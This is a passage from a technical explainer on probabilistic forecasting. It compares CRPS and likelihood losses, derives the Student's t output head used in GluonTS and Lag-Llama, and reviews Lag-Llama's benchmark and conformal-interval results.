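The CRPS removes the self-reinforcing part of the trap, much as beta-NLL with $\beta = 0.5$ does, but without an extra setting. However, it makes per-series scaling more important, because multiplying a series by 100 multiplies its CRPS by 100 but only adds a constant to its NLL. Without scaling, the largest series would dominate the loss. The weather model in *Observation Assimilation Transformer* (2026) uses the closed-form CRPS on normalized data.

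Brunzema and colleagues compared NLL and CRPS training on 18 simulated dynamical systems, changing only the loss. The models trained on the CRPS ranked better overall. In one system, 82% of the training points came from slow phases, and the larger errors in the fast phases inflated the noise level estimated by NLL training. CRPS training recovered a value close to the true one. These results concern the influence of large errors. The model had a single noise level for each variable, so it could not assign more noise to poorly fitted points and then learn less from them.

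Their data from a balancing robot are also relevant to the choice to train DeepAR on true past values. The table shows the median error at the end of a 100-step forecast.

| Inputs during training | NLL | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| True past values | 0.403 | 0.200 |
| The model's own forecasts | 0.031 | 0.021 |

The CRPS helped in both cases, but training on the model's own forecasts helped far more, although it about doubled the squared error one step ahead. Small errors grow quickly on an unstable robot but do less harm in forecasts of weekly sales, which may be why Salinas and colleagues saw no benefit from a similar change. The loss also affects whether such training works. When Brunzema and colleagues tried it on the chaotic systems, the NLL produced infinite or undefined gradients, but the CRPS did not.

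A second comparison, in *Noise Titration* (2026), used a forecaster called Fern on eight chaotic systems at horizons of 64 and 192 steps. In 13 of 16 cases, training with CRPS gave a lower squared error than training with a normal NLL that treats the outputs as independent, and two cases were ties. On the basic version of the Lorenz system at 64 steps, the error was 0.76 with CRPS and 4.29 with the NLL. These figures measure the accuracy of the point forecast, not calibration.

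Changing the loss can harm calibration. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, compared how losses penalize forecasts that are too narrow and too wide. For a normal forecast with the right location, using half the true scale raises the expected NLL by 0.81, and using double the true scale raises it by 0.32. The asymmetry is reversed for the CRPS, whose expected value rises by 0.046 and 0.092 respectively when the true scale is 1. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that the CRPS penalizes doubling the scale more than halving it for every family of distributions that differ only in scale. A network that cannot match the true distribution will therefore tend to be too wide under the normal NLL and too narrow under the CRPS. This is consistent with the sea-level pressure forecasts, for which the NLL favoured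 a wider curve than the CRPS did.

The robotics experiments show signs of this cost. Brunzema and colleagues report that their CRPS-trained model, when trained on its own forecasts, had worse coverage than a rival method on several systems. They advise tuning the regularization strength on a held-out calibration set when coverage matters. Because the gradients are bounded, rare extremes also have little influence on training. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) therefore adds a second training stage for wind-speed forecasts. The first stage is ordinary CRPS training of a truncated normal head, which rules out negative speeds. The network then trains for 50 more passes through the data with an added penalty for poor calibration or for errors at speeds above 12.5 metres per second.

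## The Student's t output layer in GluonTS

A Student's t head limits the influence of outliers, much as training on the CRPS does, but keeps the negative log-likelihood (NLL) as the loss. *GluonTS* (Alexandrov, Benidis and colleagues, 2019) presented an open-source Python library with this head as a ready-made component. Its authors worked at Amazon and included the designers of DeepAR.

GluonTS separates the distribution from the backbone, so users can combine them freely. The 2019 version offered normal, Student's t, gamma and negative binomial distributions, a binned distribution that divides the range of values into intervals, and mixtures of these. Any of them could be attached to DeepAR or to a convolutional network. GluonTS also included a Transformer, an architecture from language modelling that normally outputs a probability for each possible word. Alexandrov and colleagues replaced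 that output with the same distribution component.

The library also allowed an early comparison between DeepAR and a convolutional network with a quantile head. DeepAR had a lower CRPS on six of 11 public datasets, a higher CRPS on four and the same CRPS on the other. The two models had different backbones, so the result is weak evidence about which head is better. Alexandrov and colleagues found no method that was best on every dataset.

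Student's t later became a common default. AutoGluon, a library that automates model building, uses it for its GluonTS version of DeepAR and for a simple feed-forward network. The same kind of component appears in Hugging Face's *time series utils* (2023), a file with both Amazon and Hugging Face copyright lines.

### The density and its moments

With location $\mu$, scale $\sigma$ and degrees of freedom $\nu$, the density of Student's t distribution is

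$$f(y)=\frac{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{\nu+1}{2}\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{\nu}{2}\right)\sqrt{\pi\nu}\;\sigma}\left(1+\frac{z^2}{\nu}\right)^{-\frac{\nu+1}{2}}, \qquad z=\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The gamma function $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to non-integers, and $z$ is the distance from the centre divided by the scale. Far from the centre, the density falls as a power of the distance. With three degrees of freedom, doubling a large distance divides the density by about 16. A normal density falls much faster, as $e^{-z^2/2}$.

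Taking minus the logarithm gives the training loss:

$$-\ln f(y)=\ln\sigma+\frac{\nu+1}{2}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{z^2}{\nu}\right)+\tfrac12\ln(\pi\nu)+\ln\Gamma\!\left(\tfrac{\nu}{2}\right)-\ln\Gamma\!\left(\tfrac{\nu+1}{2}\right)$$

Only the second term depends on the error. When $\nu$ is large, this term approaches $z^2/2$, the squared-error term of the normal loss. For smaller $\nu$, it grows only logarithmically when errors are large.

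The mean and variance do not exist for every value of $\nu$, because heavy tails can make the integrals that define them diverge. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.distributions.studentT* implements these cases:

| Degrees of freedom | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| $\nu \le 1$ | undefined | undefined |
| $1 < \nu \le 2$ | $\mu$ | infinite |
| $\nu > 2$ | $\mu$ | $\sigma^2\,\nu/(\nu-2)$ |

The standard deviation is therefore larger than the scale. It is 1.73 times the scale with three degrees of freedom and 4.6 times with 2.1.

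To sample from a Student's t distribution, PyTorch draws $X$ from a standard normal distribution and $Z$ from a chi-square distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom, which has mean $\nu$. It then computes $\mu+\sigma X/\sqrt{Z/\nu}$. A Student's t distribution is thus a normal distribution whose width varies randomly from draw to draw. When $\nu$ is large, $Z/\nu$ stays close to 1, so the width hardly varies.

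### From raw outputs to valid parameters

The head computes three raw numbers, each with its own linear layer, and uses the first unchanged as the location. In Hugging Face's code, the scale and degrees of freedom come from the other two through a function called squareplus:

$$\mu=r_1,\qquad \sigma=s(r_2),\qquad \nu=2+s(r_3),\qquad s(x)=\frac{x+\sqrt{x^2+4}}{2}$$

Squareplus is always positive, because the square root is larger than the absolute value of $x$. Like softplus, it is nearly equal to $x$ for large positive inputs, but it approaches zero far more slowly for negative ones. A scale of 0.01 requires a raw output of about −100 with squareplus and about −4.6 with softplus. With squareplus, raw outputs of zero give a scale of 1 and three degrees of freedom.

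The code also sets a floor of about 0.0000001 for the scale in 32-bit arithmetic, because a function that is positive in theory can still return zero or less on a computer. For an input of −10,000, rounding removes the effect of the 4 inside squareplus, and the result is exactly zero. The GluonTS bug report *`softplus` can return negative values* (2022) documents a similar failure, in which the library's softplus returned about −0.000002 for an input of −20. The density is undefined for a negative scale, and its logarithm would stop training with an error or an invalid number.

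The constant 2 in the formula for $\nu$ keeps the variance finite, so a user who asks for a standard deviation normally gets a usable number. It also guarantees that the mean exists, which the CRPS requires. Training and quantile forecasts do not need this bound, because the NLL and the quantiles exist for any positive $\nu$. The bound prevents the head from representing the heaviest tails. With one degree of freedom, about 1 outcome in 16 lies more than ten times the scale parameter from the centre, compared with about 1 in 100 at the bound of two.

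Other implementations set a different lower bound on the degrees of freedom. In *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs*, Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025) uses an exponential for the scale and one plus softplus for the degrees of freedom, so the predicted distributions always have a mean but may have infinite variance.

### Returning to the units of the series

As in DeepAR, the network works on rescaled values, and the forecast has to return to the original units. If $a$ is the shift and $b$ the factor that the model used for a series, the forecast for the original series is the distribution of $a+bx$, where $x$ follows the head's distribution. The result is again a Student's t distribution:

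$$\mu_{\text{series}}=a+b\mu,\qquad \sigma_{\text{series}}=b\sigma,\qquad \nu_{\text{series}}=\nu$$

The degrees of freedom stay the same because they describe the shape of the curve, which doesn't depend on units.

DeepAR's original method scaled values by a factor but did not shift them. A shift helps with a series such as air pressure, which might vary by up to 10 hectopascals either side of 1,013. Dividing by the average gives values between 0.99 and 1.01, so the variation that matters is still tiny compared with the level. Subtracting 1,013 and then dividing by 10 gives values between −1 and 1.

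In DeepAR's strawberry forecast, a Student's t head with three degrees of freedom would keep the location of 105 kilograms and the scale of 20 kilograms, but its standard deviation would be about 35 kilograms.

The same operation fails for counts, because multiplying a whole number by a scale such as 1.7 usually gives a fraction. For a negative binomial head, Hugging Face's code instead adds $\ln b$ to one of the distribution's parameters, which multiplies the mean by $b$ and keeps the outcomes as whole numbers.

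### The gradient of an outlier

The main advantage of Student's t in training comes from the gradient with respect to the location. Only the logarithmic term contains $\mu$. With $e=y-\mu$ for the error, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu}=-\frac{\nu+1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\frac{e^2}{\nu\sigma^2}}\cdot\frac{2e}{\nu\sigma^2}=-\frac{(\nu+1)\,e}{\nu\sigma^2+e^2}$$

which agrees with Pourkamali-Anaraki's derivation. The normal head's gradient is $-e/\sigma^2$, which grows in proportion to the error. Under Student's t, the size of the gradient rises until the error reaches $\sqrt\nu$ scales, where it equals $(\nu+1)/(2\sqrt\nu\,\sigma)$, and then falls towards zero. The table compares the two heads for a scale of 1 and three degrees of freedom.

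| Error | Normal loss | Student's t loss | Normal gradient | Student's t gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 5.5 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 8.1 | 10 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 200.9 | 10.8 | 20 | 0.20 |

The Student's t gradient never exceeds 1.15 in this example. An outcome 5 units from the centre produces a smaller gradient for the location than an outcome 1 unit away, whereas under the normal distribution it produces one five times as large.

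Dividing the Student's t gradient by the normal gradient gives a point's weight relative to its weight under the normal, $(\nu+1)/(\nu+z^2)$. With $\nu = 3$, an outcome five scales from the centre has a weight of 4/28, or one seventh. In the random-width description of the distribution, this weight is the average of $Z/\nu$ among draws that land at that distance. Distant draws mostly come from wide normals, for which $Z/\nu$ is small. An outlier is therefore weighted like a noisy measurement, which carries little information about the centre.

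The scale benefits too. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma}=\frac{\nu}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2-e^2}{\nu\sigma^2+e^2}$$

For an error of 5 in the same example, this is −2.6, compared with −24 for the normal, so one extreme value widens the forecast much less.

However, these limits hold only for a given scale. If the scale shrinks from 1 to 0.1, the largest location gradient rises from 1.15 to 11.5. Student's t also does not prevent the trap seen in the sine-curve experiment. Once the scale has grown to match the error, the location gradient reduces to $1/|e|$ for every value of $\nu$, as it does for the normal. Poorly fitted regions can therefore still lose their influence on training, which is consistent with the less accurate locations of Student's t in the robot-arm test.

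### Intervals and the shape of the tails

A 90% interval extends 1.645 times the scale on either side of the centre for a normal distribution, and 2.353 times the scale for a Student's t with three degrees of freedom. For the strawberry forecast, with location 105 and scale 20, the normal interval is 72 to 138 kilograms and the Student's t interval is 58 to 152 kilograms.

This comparison can be misleading because the two heads would learn different scales from the same data. If the outcomes follow a Student's t with a scale of 1 and three degrees of freedom, a normal head trained with NLL learns a standard deviation of 1.73. Its 90% interval then extends 2.85 either side of the center, compared with 2.35 for the true interval. If the outcomes are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a Student's t head with its degrees of freedom fixed at three learns a scale of about 0.79. The next table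 gives the calculated coverage in each case, assuming unlimited data and the correct location.

| Stated interval | Normal head, Student's t outcomes | Student's t head, normal outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 46% |
| 80% | 89% | 81% |
| 90% | 93% | 94% |
| 99% | 97.9% | over 99.9% |

On heavy-tailed data, a normal head's intervals are much too wide in the middle of the distribution. A Student's t head on normal data has a far smaller error there. At the 99% level, outcomes fall outside the normal head's interval at twice the stated 1% rate. Almost none fall outside the Student's t head's interval, because it is much wider than normal data require.

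Applications that depend on rare events are especially sensitive to the distribution's tails. Alexandrov and colleagues used a trained DeepAR model to detect anomalies in electricity consumption, marking hours whose predicted tail probability was below 1 in 10,000. For a normal distribution, that upper-tail threshold is 3.7 scale units above the centre. For a Student's t, it is 5.7 units above with ten degrees of freedom and 22 with three, so a detector using three degrees of freedom would not flag a value 20 units above the centre.

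Heavy tails also affect autoregressive sampling. With three degrees of freedom, about 1 draw in 470 lies more than ten times the scale parameter from the centre, whereas a normal head would practically never produce such a draw. If DeepAR samples 200 paths over 30 steps, it will make about 13 of these draws on average, and it feeds each one back into the network as if it were an observed past value.

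### Learning the degrees of freedom

The estimate of $\nu$ depends on a few extreme values, because ordinary outcomes carry little information about how heavy the tails are. In the location and scale example with $\nu=3$, an outcome one scale from the centre has a loss gradient of −0.05 with respect to $\nu$, a slight push towards lighter tails. An outcome five scales away has a gradient of 0.50, a much stronger push towards heavier tails. The gradient also shrinks as $\nu$ rises, because the distribution is then close to normal. At $\nu=30$, an outcome one scale from the centre has a gradient of only −0.0005.

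Under standard large-sample theory, the degrees of freedom estimated from 1,000 independent outcomes of one fixed Student's t distribution have a standard error of about 0.3 when the true value is 3, and about 2.8 when it is 10. Estimation is harder in forecasting because each forecast has its own distribution and only one outcome, so the model has to learn the tails by pooling situations with similar features.

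The scale and the degrees of freedom also partly trade off. The two distributions in this table have the same 90% interval:

| Degrees of freedom | Scale | 50% interval | 90% interval | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | ±0.76 | ±2.35 | ±5.84 |
| 10 | 1.30 | ±0.91 | ±2.35 | ±4.12 |

A network that overestimates the degrees of freedom can partly compensate with a larger scale. Its 90% intervals may then be accurate while its 99% intervals are much too narrow. Because the two parameters can partly offset each other, a head's scale alone is not a reliable measure of uncertainty.

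One way to avoid these problems is to fix $\nu$ in advance. In *Parameter-efficient deep probabilistic forecasting*, Sprangers, Schelter and de Rijke (2021) set it to 3 for BiTCN, a convolutional forecaster whose head outputs only a location and a scale. They expected the heavy tails to capture rare events better and to keep the loss numerically stable over a wide range of inputs. To test this choice, they trained the same network with a normal head on the hourly electricity use of 370 customers and on freeway occupancy, with five random seeds each. The normal head trained stably only with gradient clipping, which caps the size of each training step and adds a setting to tune.

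| Error measure (lower is better) | Electricity, normal | Electricity, Student's t | Traffic, normal | Traffic, Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric percentage error | 0.117 | 0.089 | 0.175 | 0.127 |
| Normalized root-mean-square error | 0.713 | 0.648 | 0.404 | 0.372 |
| Mean pinball loss, nine deciles | 0.062 | 0.052 | 0.115 | 0.091 |

Student's t reduced the errors by 8% to 27%, often more than the 5% to 15% that the paper's text gives. Its results also varied less between seeds. The fixed head improved the point forecasts as well as the quantiles, which fits the smaller influence of outliers on the location. But the test covers two datasets, and clipping may account for part of the normal head's deficit. Sprangers and colleagues did not measure coverage or compare the fixed value with a learned one, so the experiment supports heavy tails in general more than the number 3. (Their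 printed loss formula omits the $\ln\sigma$ term. Without it, the loss would keep falling as the scale grew, so anyone reimplementing the method should add it.)

Learning the degrees of freedom makes more sense when one model has to forecast many kinds of series, since tails that suit share prices may be too heavy for temperatures. TorchUncertainty's *torch_uncertainty.layers.distributions.StudentTLinear* layer learns the degrees of freedom, with a default minimum of 2, unless the user supplies a fixed value.

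### Skewed data, counts and zeros

Student's t is symmetric and has one peak, whatever the values of its three parameters. If a shop's stock tomorrow could be near 20 or near 200 units, depending on whether a delivery arrives, a single Student's t that covers both outcomes also assigns probability to the empty range between them. Symmetry is a problem for quantities that cannot be negative. For a slow-selling product, a forecast with location 1, scale 1 and three degrees of freedom assigns a 20% probability to negative sales.

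Exact zeros cause a less obvious failure. Suppose the network cannot distinguish a group of days on which sales are usually zero. It can set the location to zero and shrink the scale, which raises the density at zero in proportion to $1/\sigma$. The density at any other value falls in proportion to $\sigma^\nu$. If a share $p$ of the outcomes is zero, the average loss for a very small scale is therefore

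$$\big(p-(1-p)\,\nu\big)\ln\sigma+\text{constant}$$

When the share of zeros, $p$, exceeds $\nu/(\nu+1)$, this loss falls without limit as the scale approaches zero. The threshold is 75% zeros for three degrees of freedom and two thirds for the lowest value that the Hugging Face mapping allows. Above the threshold, minimizing the loss pushes the forecast probability of any sales toward zero, and only the floor on the scale limits this. A normal head does not collapse unless every outcome is zero, because its squared-error term on days with sales grows faster than its log-scale term falls. A negative binomial head is safer for series with this many zeros.

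GluonTS offers mixtures and transformed distributions, which address some of these problems. A mixture can have several peaks or a skewed shape, although mixtures of Student's t distributions can be unstable to train in very large models. The library can also pass a distribution through an invertible function. If the head predicts the logarithm of sales, the forecast for sales is always positive and has a longer right tail. With Student's t, however, this transformation makes the mean of the forecast infinite for any finite $\nu$, because the exponential function grows faster than the tails shrink. The median and other quantiles remain usable, but the average over sample paths does not converge to a finite value as the number of paths grows.

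## Lag-Llama, a foundation model with a Student's t head

In GluonTS, users attach a Student's t head to a network and train both on their own series. Lag-Llama is a foundation model with the same kind of head, which has to produce a suitable location, scale and degrees of freedom for series that were not in the training data. Rasul, Ashok and colleagues described a first version in the workshop paper *Lag-Llama* (October 2023). They revised it heavily and released the trained weights in February 2024.

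Lag-Llama is named after Llama, Meta's family of language models, and borrows parts of its architecture but none of its weights. An earlier commercial foundation model, TimeGPT-1, made point forecasts and then added intervals with conformal prediction, which sets their width from past errors. Rasul and colleagues instead had the network output the distribution directly.

### From lagged values to a distribution for the next step

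A transformer processes a sequence of vectors known as tokens. In a language model, each token stands for a word or part of a word. In Lag-Llama, each token stands for one time step, and it contains the value at that step together with earlier values at fixed distances, or lags:

$$\mathbf{c}_t[j] = x_{t-\mathcal{L}[j]}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}[j]$ is the $j$-th lag on a list that covers the usual cycles of quarterly, monthly, weekly, daily, hourly and per-second data. For a shop's daily strawberry sales, Saturday's token might include sales from Saturday, Friday and the previous Saturday. The same list is used for every series, so a lag of 24 steps means the same hour yesterday in hourly data and more than three weeks ago in daily data. The token also includes date features such as the hour, day of the week and month. These help the model tell the two cases apart, because the hour changes at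 every step in hourly data but not in daily data.

Many other time-series transformers split the series into patches, short runs of consecutive values, and turn each patch into a token. Rasul and colleagues preferred lags because they line up with seasonal cycles and never mix later values into a token, which keeps step-by-step training and sampling simple. But the model needs history going back to the longest lag, even though its context is only 32 tokens long.

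A linear layer turns each token into 144 features, which then pass through eight transformer layers. Each transformer layer updates the features at each time step using a weighted average of features from that step and earlier ones. A mask excludes later steps so that the model cannot use future values in its forecast. Language models commonly use this decoder-only transformer design. The head then maps the 144 features to the three parameters of a Student's t distribution for the next value. This mapping uses 144 weights and one offset for each distribution parameter, which makes up 435 of the model's 2,449,299 parameters. The backbone therefore does nearly all the computation that determines the width of an interval.

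Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the true next values. Like DeepAR, the model forecasts by autoregressive sampling, here with 100 paths. Because the head predicts only one step at a time, the same model can forecast any horizon. But the network takes each draw as input more than once. In an hourly series, a value drawn for 3 p.m. today is the latest value at the next step and yesterday's value a day later, so an extreme draw can disturb a path long after it occurred.

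As in DeepAR, few of the sampled paths reach the tails. With 100 paths, the range from the lowest to the highest value covers only 98% of the predicted distribution on average, so a user who needs a 99% interval has to draw more paths.

### Standardization by median and interquartile range

Lag-Llama puts all series on a common scale by subtracting the median of the input window and dividing by its interquartile range (IQR), the width of the middle half of the values:

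$$\tilde x_t = \frac{x_t - \operatorname{med}(x)}{\mathrm{IQR}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{IQR}(x) = \operatorname{med}(\text{upper half}) - \operatorname{med}(\text{lower half})$$

Suppose the greengrocer sold 90, 94, 97, 99, 101, 104 and 108 kilograms on seven ordinary days and 300 on the day of a street festival. The median is 100. The medians of the lower and upper halves are 95.5 and 106, so the IQR is 10.5. Subtracting the median and dividing by the IQR puts the ordinary days between −0.95 and 0.76 and the festival at 19. The festival raises the mean to 124 and the standard deviation to 67. Standardizing with those instead would put the ordinary days between −0.51 and −0.24, a range about a sixth as wide.

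The festival itself becomes more extreme in the new units, which a Student's t head tolerates better than a normal one.

The formula in the February paper defines the two halves by position in the window, which is correct only if the values are in ascending order. Applied to a series in time order, it would subtract the typical level of the earlier half from that of the later half, giving a result close to zero for a stable series and negative for a falling one. Anyone who reimplements the method therefore has to sort the values first. Even the correct IQR is zero when more than three quarters of the values are identical, as with a product that rarely sells, so the denominator needs a minimum value.

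Standardization also removes the level and spread of the window. A shop that sells 2 kilograms a day and a wholesaler that sells 2 tonnes can produce identical standardized inputs, yet the shop is much more likely to have a day with no sales. Lag-Llama therefore adds the level and spread to every token. The October version added $\operatorname{sign}(m)\ln(1+|m|)$ and $\ln s$, where $m$ is the mean and $s$ is a measure of spread. The logarithms keep these inputs in a manageable range, so that a mean of 100 becomes 4.6 and a mean of one million becomes 13.8. The network can then learn, for example, to predict wider distributions for series at a low level, which tend to vary more in relative terms.

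### The choice of a simple head

Rasul and colleagues chose Student's t to keep the model as simple as possible. They left two more flexible options, normalizing flows and copulas, for later work, noting that these could make training harder. A normalizing flow transforms a simple distribution with learned invertible functions and can give it almost any shape. A copula describes the dependence between several variables separately from the distribution of each one.

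The paper's list of contributions also mentions an implicit quantile network, a head that outputs the quantile at any level the user requests. One author added it for experiments, but the result tables contain only the Student's t version. Lag-Llama thus shows that a foundation model can work with a Student's t head, but gives no evidence that this head is better than another on the same backbone.

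### From the workshop version to the release

The head stayed the same between October 2023 and February 2024, but much of what surrounded it changed.

| | October 2023 | February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Series for pretraining | 305,443 | 7,965 |
| Inputs besides lags | Window statistics | Window statistics, date features |
| Standardization | Mean and variance | Median and IQR |
| Unseen test datasets | 2 | 7 |
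| Fine-tuning tests | No | Yes |

The early results were mixed. On freeway traffic, the October version had a CRPS of 0.149 without any training on that dataset, better than the 0.166 of the best models trained on it. On weekly series from the M4 forecasting competition, its CRPS was 0.069, worse than the best trained model's 0.041. Rasul and colleagues also trained versions with between about 1,000 and 30 million parameters, and those with about one million or more beat the trained baselines on the traffic data. The released model has about 2.45 million parameters, which is small for a foundation model, and training it took only a single graphics processor with 12 gigabytes of memory.

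The February paper uses 27 datasets from six domains: energy, transport, nature, air quality, cloud computing and economics. Twenty of them form the pretraining corpus, which contains 7,965 series and about 352 million windows. Each window has a length of one, so this figure is the number of observations. The other seven datasets are for testing.

Although the corpus contains many datasets, wind farms in Australia account for 51% of the observations and household electricity meters in London for another 38%. The only economic dataset, on exchange rates, is in the test group, so the model had no financial data from which to learn how scale and tail weight depend on recent history.

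### Results on seven unseen datasets

Rasul and colleagues compared Lag-Llama with 13 methods trained on each test dataset. They ranked all methods on each dataset by CRPS and averaged the ranks, including Lag-Llama both zero-shot (without further training) and fine-tuned. Fine-tuned Lag-Llama came first, with an average rank of 2.786. Zero-shot Lag-Llama averaged 6.714, behind five of the trained methods, the best of which was the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) at 5.000.

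The next table gives the CRPS for each dataset. The paper scores only the last forecast window of each series, so the number of scored values is the number of series times the horizon.

| Dataset | Scored values | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Best trained method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 90,300 | 0.164 | 0.132 | 0.134 |
| Pedestrian counts | 3,168 | 0.285 | 0.227 | 0.223 |
| Cloud requests | 600 | 0.090 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
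| Cloud platform delay | 600 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.068 |
| Exchange rates | 240 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Beijing air pollution | 192 | 0.130 | 0.125 | 0.057 |
| Electricity transformer | 24 | 0.063 | 0.017 | 0.030 |

Fine-tuning reduced the error on six of the seven datasets and raised it slightly on platform delay. The fine-tuned model had the lowest error on three datasets. On weather, its lead over the next method was small compared with the variation between training runs. On the transformer data, its lead was large, but that result depends on 24 values covering six hours. An average rank gives those 24 values as much influence as the 90,300 from the weather stations, so the gap between the average ranks of 2.786 and 5.000 is less reliable than it looks.

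The "unseen" datasets also differ in how new they are to the model. The pretraining corpus includes hourly data from the same electrical transformer, pollution measurements from elsewhere in Beijing and other measurements from the same cloud service. Exchange rates are the only test data from an entirely new domain. On these, zero-shot Lag-Llama scored 0.011, slightly worse than the 0.008 of the best methods trained on them.

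The comparison provides little evidence about output heads. The trained baselines included DeepAR, for which AutoGluon uses a Student's t head by default. Rasul and colleagues gave five others a distribution head and the same scaling as Lag-Llama, because most were originally point forecasters. TFT, the strongest baseline, was designed to output quantiles, but its backbone also differs from Lag-Llama's.

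Another experiment gave every model only the most recent part of each training history. Lag-Llama started from its pretrained weights, and three other models started from scratch. The table shows each model's average rank among the four.

| History available | Lag-Llama | TFT | PatchTST | DeepAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.86 | 2.00 | 2.71 | 3.43 |
| 40% | 1.50 | 2.50 | 2.93 | 3.07 |
| 60% | 1.57 | 2.43 | 2.93 | 3.07 |
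| 80% | 1.43 | 2.43 | 2.71 | 3.43 |

Lag-Llama's lead was smallest with 20% of the history, although one would expect pretraining to help most when data are scarce. This is partly due to the exchange-rate data, where Lag-Llama's CRPS was 0.017 with 20% of the history, almost twice TFT's 0.009. With 40%, Lag-Llama's fell to 0.009. On the transformer and cloud-request data, by contrast, using more than 20% of the history brought no improvement. A new domain seems to need more data for fine-tuning, which is plausible because the head has to relearn the usual size of errors.

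Lag-Llama also did poorly on some of its own pretraining data. On solar power, its CRPS was 1.536, compared with 0.446 for DeepAR and 0.404 for the best method. According to the October paper's plots, this score is the mean weighted quantile loss, which divides the error by the total size of the outcomes. Forecasting zero at every step would score 1. Solar output is exactly zero every night, and many exact zeros can make the scale of a Student's t head collapse. But such a collapse cannot fully explain the result if DeepAR had the same kind of head. The shared training budget may also matter, because Lag-Llama saw less of each dataset than a model trained on that dataset alone.

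### CRPS without coverage

All of these results are CRPS values. Rasul and colleagues plotted 50% and 90% intervals for a few series but did not report how often outcomes fell inside them, which they could have counted from the same 100 paths. The count would have been informative for the weather data but not for the transformer data, where the share of 24 values falling inside a 90% interval has a standard error of 6 percentage points even if the errors are independent.

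The CRPS is a weak substitute for such a count. Fine-tuning lowered Lag-Llama's CRPS on the weather data by 20%, but better locations alone could explain the drop, even if the intervals remained too narrow or too wide.

The average rank removes even more information, because it records only the order of the methods.

### Accuracy in tests by other researchers

*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark that many later foundation models use, does not fill this gap because it did not include Lag-Llama. It compared 17 methods, including four foundation models, on 23 test datasets with 144,000 series. Aksu and colleagues criticized the narrow data behind earlier evaluations and noted that Lag-Llama's corpus has about 8,000 series, all treated one variable at a time.

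Their results are still relevant to Lag-Llama, which forecasts one step at a time. Chronos, a foundation model from Amazon, does too, although it predicts probabilities for a fixed set of value ranges instead of a Student's t distribution. The average CRPS rank of its base version worsened from 6.2 at short horizons to 10.7 at long ones. PatchTST, which was trained on each dataset and forecasts the whole horizon at once, improved from 6.9 to 4.4. Aksu and colleagues attribute the decline of Chronos to errors that accumulate when a model feeds its forecasts back as inputs. Lag-Llama does the same, so it probably has the same weakness, though measuring the effect at long horizons would require a separate test.

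The paper that introduced that model, *Chronos* (2024), does include Lag-Llama among its baselines. It compares them on 15 datasets that were in Chronos's training data and 27 that were not, and Chronos did better overall in both groups. However, the paper evaluates distributions with the weighted quantile loss, which has the same limitation as the CRPS.

Lag-Llama did well in a more recent test on road traffic. In *Zero-shot traffic flow prediction with foundation models*, Li, Zhao and Wang (2026) compared Lag-Llama and Chronos, both without further training, with three networks trained on traffic data from Glasgow, at a horizon of six hours. The data were hourly counts from 470 sensors between October 2019 and September 2023, a period that includes the COVID-19 lockdowns. The foundation models were more accurate both in normal conditions and during disruptions. Longer input windows and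 larger models improved accuracy further but increased running time.

Lag-Llama's pretraining corpus contains freeway occupancy from San Francisco and taxi-style trips from New York, so the model had already been trained on hourly traffic data. The six-hour horizon also gives sampled errors little time to accumulate. The Glasgow result is therefore good evidence for short traffic forecasts but weaker evidence for other uses.

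### Conformal intervals around Lag-Llama's forecasts

Coverage figures for Lag-Llama do exist, but they belong to a different kind of interval. Achour, Bouher and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for time series forecasting*, took only a point forecast from each model and built intervals around it with split conformal prediction. For a 90% interval, the method works as follows:

1. The model forecasts a stretch of past data whose outcomes are already on record.
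2. The absolute errors $|y_i - \hat y_i|$ of these $n$ forecasts go into ascending order.
3. The error at position $\lceil 0.9\,(n+1) \rceil$ becomes the half-width $\hat q$.
4. Each new interval runs from $\hat y - \hat q$ to $\hat y + \hat q$.

In one test, the half-width of Lag-Llama's intervals was the 1,549th smallest of its 1,720 past errors. If past and future errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the intervals contain at least 90% of outcomes on average, however bad the model is, though a worse model gets wider intervals. Foundation models suit this method because they need no training data from the series, which leaves more of the history for measuring errors.

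The data were hourly electricity demand in Texas, daily and weekly withdrawals from cash machines, and monthly series from the M3 forecasting competition. None of the foundation models in the study was trained on these datasets. The table gives results for the shortest horizon of each dataset and includes Chronos-Bolt, a faster successor to Chronos, for comparison. Errors are relative to those of a naive forecast that repeats the last value, so a figure above 1 means the model did worse than that forecast.

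| Dataset | Error, Lag-Llama | Error, Chronos-Bolt | Coverage, Lag-Llama | Coverage, Chronos-Bolt | Lag-Llama width relative to Chronos-Bolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 1 year of history | 0.65 | 0.43 | 89.0% | 86.3% | 1.70 |
| Electricity, 3 months of history | 0.90 | 0.36 | 88.7% | 91.3% | 1.82 |
| Cash machines, daily | 0.75 | 0.37 | 93.7% | 97.7% | 1.68 |
| Cash machines, weekly | 1.06 | 0.85 | 94.8% | 97.3% | 0.96 |
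| M3, monthly | 1.50 | 0.81 | 90.2% | 92.5% | 1.64 |

Across all 15 combinations of dataset and horizon, Lag-Llama's intervals had coverage between 88.7% and 96.3%. The conformal procedure is responsible for this apparently good calibration, since the naive forecast achieved between 83.7% and 94.6% with the same procedure. The interval widths are more informative. In four of the five rows, Lag-Llama's intervals were 64% to 82% wider than those of Chronos-Bolt because its point forecasts were less accurate.

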